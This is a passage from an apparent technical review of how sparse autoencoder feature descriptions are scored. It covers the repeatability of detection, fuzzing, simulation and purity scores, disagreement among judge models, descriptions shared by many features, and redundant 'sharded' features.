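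Simulation and purity scores are fairly repeatable when only the wording changes, but a new random draw makes them almost useless for comparing individual features. Detection scores are the most repeatable overall, although their repeatability is also poor across corpora and draws. Fuzzing scores have poor repeatability in every row.

Low agreement between corpora is not always a fault, because a feature for source code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But scores also differed between the Pile and C4, which are both general text.

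For one feature in Pythia-160M, three of five draws led to the same description, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but the purity scores were 0.40, 0.79 and 0.42. The simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, while detection was 0.65 each time. Since the wording was the same, the differences must come from the test text or the judge model. Similar descriptions across runs therefore don't show that the scores are stable.

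### Pipeline choices and SAE architecture

Researchers often use these scores to decide which SAE design is best. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore estimated how much of the variation came from each of the five things they changed:

| Score | Largest source, Pythia-160M | Largest source, Apertus-8B | SAE architecture (Pythia, Apertus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Random draw, 50% | Random draw, 47% | 2%, 3% |
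| Detection | Corpus, 60% | Corpus, 46% | 1%, 15% |
| Fuzzing | Corpus, 48% | Wording, 57% | 0%, 0% |
| Purity | Random draw, 63% | Random draw, 62% | 0%, 1% |

The choices made in testing affected every score more than the architecture did, but the exact percentages are less certain. The paper's main text gives 67% for purity on Pythia-160M while its results table gives 63%, and several other figures also differ between the two. The five shares also add up to about 100%, so they seem to leave out the differences between features.

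These results are a bigger problem for judging single features than for comparing averages, because random errors mostly cancel out. If each score is off by about 0.2 at random, the average of 250 scores is off by only about 0.013. This doesn't help with errors that affect all features in the same direction, and the random draws had such errors:

| Draw | Average purity, Pythia-160M | Average purity, Apertus-8B | Average simulation, Pythia-160M | Average simulation, Apertus-8B |
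|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

Average scores vary from draw to draw, although Van der Ben and colleagues write that they are stable under most conditions. They are stable across corpora, where average purity on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.62 and 0.63. Across draws, the averages rise and fall together in two models with entirely different features, which would not happen if the samples were random and independent. Each draw may have taken the same positions from every feature's list of 100 passages.

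Two SAEs tested on different draws could therefore differ by 0.3 in average purity because of the draws alone. Testing both on the same draws would avoid this, but the scores of single features would still be unreliable. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing the shifts between draws would raise the intraclass correlation for purity only to about 0.1 on Pythia-160M and about 0 on Apertus-8B.

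### Rankings of the best features

People often use scores to pick features for steering or closer study, so van der Ben and colleagues also checked whether the same features came out on top each time. They divided the number of features shared by two top-ten lists by the number of distinct features across both lists, then divided the result by its value for random lists. They called this ratio the lift. With 250 features, two random lists share 0.4 features on average and have a lift of about 1, while identical lists have a lift of 49.

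Paraphrasing the descriptions hardly changed the top-ten lists. For purity, the lift was 42.9 on Pythia-160M and 30.2 on Apertus-8B, so about eight or nine of the ten features stayed the same. Between random draws, the lift was only 1.7 and 2.2, and two lists shared about one feature, so the ten purest features in a single draw were mostly there by luck.

### Why these scores are so unstable

Part of the instability comes from small samples. Detection used ten activating and ten non-activating passages, so each answer by the judge model changed the score by 0.05. Within a single draw on Pythia-160M, the standard deviation of the detection scores was also about 0.05, so features typically differed by about one answer.

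Some purity scores probably depended on even less text. Several unrelated features have a purity of exactly 0.639, the average precision when three matching passages rank second, third and fourth. FADE uses a much larger sample, so its purity scores should be steadier than those from this study's version.

Van der Ben and colleagues also simulated activations differently from OpenAI's original method. They prompted for one prediction per passage, whereas OpenAI's method predicts the activation on every token. A correlation over a few strongly activating passages is unstable.

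Fuzzing averaged between 0.52 and 0.57 in nearly every condition, too close to the 0.5 expected from guessing to reliably separate features. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on fuzzing alone, but Paulo and colleagues found that it agreed better with human ratings than detection or simulation did. The setup that produced the near-chance scores may have been a poor version of the test.

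The study didn't check the clarity, responsiveness or faithfulness scores. Responsiveness uses the same rated sentences as purity, so a new sample would affect both. Clarity would vary with the text the judge model writes, and faithfulness with the sentences the subject model continues. An evaluator could check clarity by generating a second set of text, and faithfulness by drawing another 50 sentences.

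### A stability check and a reporting checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues suggest a stability check before comparing SAEs. The evaluator scores the same features several times while changing only one factor, normally the random draw because it takes the fewest resources to repeat. The scores pass if the intraclass correlation is at least 0.5 and the lift is at least 2. None of the four scores reached an intraclass correlation of 0.5 across draws on either model.

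The pass mark for lift is lenient, because with 250 features, a lift of 2 means that two top-ten lists share less than one feature on average. Anyone choosing individual features should want a much higher value.

Averaging several draws would help. If a single run has an intraclass correlation of r, the average of n runs has a reliability of

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For detection on Pythia-160M, r is 0.18, so averaging five draws would give a reliability of about 0.5, and averaging 14 would give about 0.75. Each draw took about five language-model calls per feature, including the call that wrote the description.

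They also propose a checklist of what every study should report:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Its name, its size and the kind of text |
| Sampling | The number of activating examples and how the researchers chose them |
| Draws | The number of independent draws, with a warning if there was only one |
| Explainer model | Its name and version |
| Stability | The intraclass correlation, the lift or both |

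The checklist omits the judge model, which the study never varied. It also omits the non-activating text, although purity depends heavily on how much of the sample matches the description. Evaluators should report both.

### Mistakes by the judge model

A score can be repeatable and still wrong if the judge model makes the same mistake every time. Puri and colleagues compared other judge models with GPT-4o on FADE's three-point scale, and partial matches, the middle rating, were the hardest class. FADE discards every sentence with that rating, so these errors affect which sentences count toward the score.

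In the earlier example with seven activating sentences and a purity of 0.52, the strongest activation came from a sentence rated 0. If another judge model had rated it 1, FADE would have dropped the sentence, and purity would have risen to 0.73, while responsiveness would have risen only from 0.955 to 0.975. One borderline rating near the top of the list can therefore affect purity more than dozens further down.

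A judge model can also agree with GPT-4o without being accurate. If GPT-4o reads a vague description too generously, a judge that makes the same mistake will look better than one that reads it correctly.

Models can also favour text from their own family. Van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash both to write the paraphrases and to judge them. When GPT-4o mini instead wrote the paraphrases for Pythia-160M, the intraclass correlation for purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46. Detection stayed about the same, at 0.82 and 0.87. Purity may therefore be more sensitive to wording than the main results suggest.

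Liu and colleagues compared two judge models, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on DAFI's descriptions. The judges agreed on 87.1% of pass decisions for output descriptions and 80.4% for functional descriptions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the descriptions without access to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores.

These percentages make the agreement look stronger than it is, because most of the descriptions passed. If two judge models each passed 85% of the functional descriptions at random, they would agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, so an agreement of 80.4% would be only slightly better than chance. The two models' actual pass rates may differ from this example, but disagreement on one description in five is substantial for a test that decides what DAFI revises.

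People agreed more closely with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated the functional descriptions of 40 features without seeing the model's scores or each other's ratings. Their pass decisions matched the model's for 38 and 37 of the 40 features (95.0% and 92.5%). The rank correlations were 0.81 and 0.78. With only 40 features, the true agreement for the 95.0% figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 99%.

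Nobody rated the output descriptions, so an evaluator who relies on the output score could have someone label the promoted tokens for 20 or 30 features and compare those labels with the score.

### When one description fits many features

Even a perfect judge model would not detect that hundreds of features had the same description. McCann calls this descriptive collision and treats it as the reverse of polysemanticity (*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, 2026).

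McCann examined 722 features in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that Samuel Marks and colleagues had described by hand for their Sparse Feature Circuits project. There were only 235 different descriptions, and 82.1% of the features shared a description with at least one other. The most common, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features at 18 places in the two models. Some of the annotators' notes show differences between these features, such as activating only in algebra or mainly on the object of a preposition.

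To measure how well descriptions identify features, McCann calculates how much information they provide:

resolution = log₂ N − Σ (n_a / N) × log₂ n_a

Here N is the number of features, and n_a is the number that have description a. Suppose four of eight features are described as "plural nouns", two as "verbs", and the other two each have a unique description. Picking out one feature from eight takes 3 bits. After reading the description, a person still needs 4/8 × 2 + 2/8 × 1 = 1.25 bits on average. The descriptions therefore provide 1.75 bits, or 58% of the 3 bits needed.

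For the 722 real features, the descriptions provided 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven features. The share was lower for Gemma (61.8%) than for Pythia (80.9%).

These numbers probably don't apply to SAE features in general. Most of the common descriptions concern singular and plural nouns, verbs and subjects, so the features are much more alike than a random sample would be. The descriptions are also short, averaging three words, whereas many explainer models write whole sentences. Finally, people usually know which model and layer a feature comes from, and this distinguishes many of the 101 features described as "plural nouns".

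McCann treats two descriptions as the same only if their wording is identical, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different, although they would be hard to tell apart in use. McCann expects machine-written descriptions to collide at least as often, but didn't test any.

### Why the usual scores miss collisions

McCann proves that two features with the same description and the same activation pattern on the test text must get the same detection score. The proof is trivial and also applies to FADE's input-side scores, because each one compares a description with a single feature.

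If the features behave differently, though, some of these tests can reveal the problem. For example, if one "plural nouns" feature activates only in algebra, its clarity will be low, as for any description that is too broad. The problem is harder to notice when the description is accurate for each feature, either because the features are near duplicates or because they differ only in their effect on the output.

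McCann proposes discrimination scoring to test for collisions directly. For each feature, the evaluator finds the eight others that activate on the most similar text. For each of these neighbours, the evaluator collects pairs of passages, one that activates only the original feature and one that activates only the neighbour. A judge model then uses the original feature's description to estimate how likely that feature is to activate on each passage. The score is the share of pairs in which the passage that activates the original feature gets the higher estimate.

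The string-and-citrus feature shows what this could add. Suppose one of its neighbours activates on all string instruments, including guitars and harps. The passages that activate only the string-and-citrus feature are about citrus fruit, half of them about lemons, and the passages that activate only the neighbour are about guitars and harps. If the judge model guesses whenever neither passage or both passages fit, the expected scores are:

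| Description | Discrimination score |
|---|---|
| "Musical instruments and fruit" | 0.50 |
| "Violins and lemons" | 0.75 |
| "Bowed string instruments" | 0.50 |
| "Bowed string instruments and citrus fruit" | 1.00 |

The detection score and all four FADE scores were the same for "Violins and lemons" and "Bowed string instruments". This test separates them because the neighbouring feature covers the string instruments, so only the fruit matters. The result would depend on which neighbours the SAE contains.

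McCann didn't run discrimination scoring on any features, so its accuracy with real judge models is unknown. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, it would take about 32 times as much compute as detection. Using it only for features whose descriptions look alike would take less.

The other proposal, collision-adjusted detection, takes almost no extra computation. It divides a feature's detection score by the number of features with the same description. But it can rank a useless description above a good one. Two features that share an accurate description might each score 0.95 on detection, which the adjustment halves to 0.475, while a unique description no better than guessing keeps its score of 0.50. Adding an irrelevant word to a shared description would also remove the penalty, because the description would then be unique.

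### Testing the whole set of features

Collisions can also come from the SAE itself, when it has several features for one concept. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that evaluators should first decide what a complete set of features is for. Their answer is that each feature should be an atomic interpretable unit, a basic part to which someone explaining the model can assign a share of the credit for an output. This leads to five requirements for the whole set:

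| Requirement | Meaning | How they measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | No two features stand for the same concept | Similarity of the vectors that features add to the activations |
| Completeness | The features cover all the concepts | How well the SAE reproduces the model's activations |
| Monosemanticity | Each feature stands for one concept | Whether a description predicts the order of activations |
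| No dead units | Every feature activates on something | How often each feature activates |
| Sparsity | Few features are active at once | Average number of active features |

Only the monosemanticity test uses descriptions, so most of the framework concerns the SAE.

Zhang and Wang also point out that an average over all features gives a rarely active feature the same weight as one that is active almost everywhere. They therefore measure dominance, a feature's share of the total activation on a given input. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, made up 7.8% of the total activation. In some SAEs they made up more than 30%.

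This could change how an evaluator interprets FADE's averages. Suppose a quarter of the features produce 80% of the activation and have an average purity of 0.5, while the rest average 0.7. The plain average is 0.65, but weighted by activation it is 0.54. Someone using the features to explain what the model does would mostly rely on the less pure ones.

### Ranking text by activation strength

For monosemanticity, Zhang and Wang propose a test called DAME. They sort the features into four groups by dominance and sample from each group. For each feature, they give a judge model the description and three passages, one each with low, medium and high activation. The judge ranks the passages by activation, and the score is the share of rankings that are fully correct. Guessing would score about 17%, since three passages have six possible orders.

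A description might correctly list two things that activate a feature but be wrong about which activates it more strongly, and detection can't test for that error. In a test with 80 synthetic features, Zhang and Wang swapped the strong and medium activations without changing which inputs were active. DAME rated the correct description higher for all 80 features. Metrics that only measure whether the feature activates did so for at most 22.

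When DAME was run on more than 600 SAEs, the judge model ordered 61.8% of the questions correctly for the most dominant quarter of features, compared with 64.1% for the other three quarters. The most dominant features did worse in 65.2% of the SAEs. The difference is only 2.3 points, and it varied from 5.9 points for one architecture to none for two others. One of those two is JumpReLU, the architecture of the Gemma Scope SAEs used in many studies of feature descriptions.

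The gap could mean that dominant features are more polysemantic or that explainer models describe them worse. Zhang and Wang found that it persisted with longer descriptions, with other explainer and judge models, and after matching features by how often they activate. They also found it without a judge model, in synthetic SAEs whose concepts they knew in advance. This makes it more likely that the features themselves cause at least part of the gap. But dominance doesn't measure a feature's effect on the output, and a feature with a large share of the activation doesn't necessarily have a large effect.

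### Features with different inputs and the same effect

To measure redundancy, Zhang and Wang compare the vectors that features add to the model's activations, rather than the weights that decide when each feature activates. Training already discourages two features from activating on the same text, because that would waste some of the SAE's limited number of active features. But the usual training objective doesn't discourage two features from adding the same vector at different times.

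A pair of features counts as redundant if their vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times as many redundant connections per feature as the average active feature. Features with similar vectors also tended to have similar descriptions (a rank correlation of 0.42), so redundancy probably causes some of the collisions that McCann describes.

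One pair of features from an SAE for Pythia-160M shows why input-side scores can miss the problem. One feature activates on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose". They activated 316 and 57 times in the test text, but only 7 times together. Zhang and Wang added each feature's vector at places where neither was active. Both raised the score of the same target token, "aim", by about the same amount, and their effects across the prompts were nearly parallel (a cosine similarity of 0.94).

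Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. Input descriptions of the two features could be accurate, specific and distinct, and score high on clarity and purity. Their output descriptions would be nearly the same. Someone who switches off only the "the" feature to remove the effect would leave it intact wherever the text has a possessive. DECODE's category for features that divide a concept arbitrarily covers a related problem, but only on the input side.

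Sharding is probably not the most common kind of redundancy. Among pairs of features with similar vectors, 21.5% activated in largely separate places. In another 15.3%, one feature activated mostly where the other did, which can be a sign of feature absorption. Before using a feature to explain or change a model, an evaluator can look up the features with the most similar vectors and check whether steering them has the same effect.
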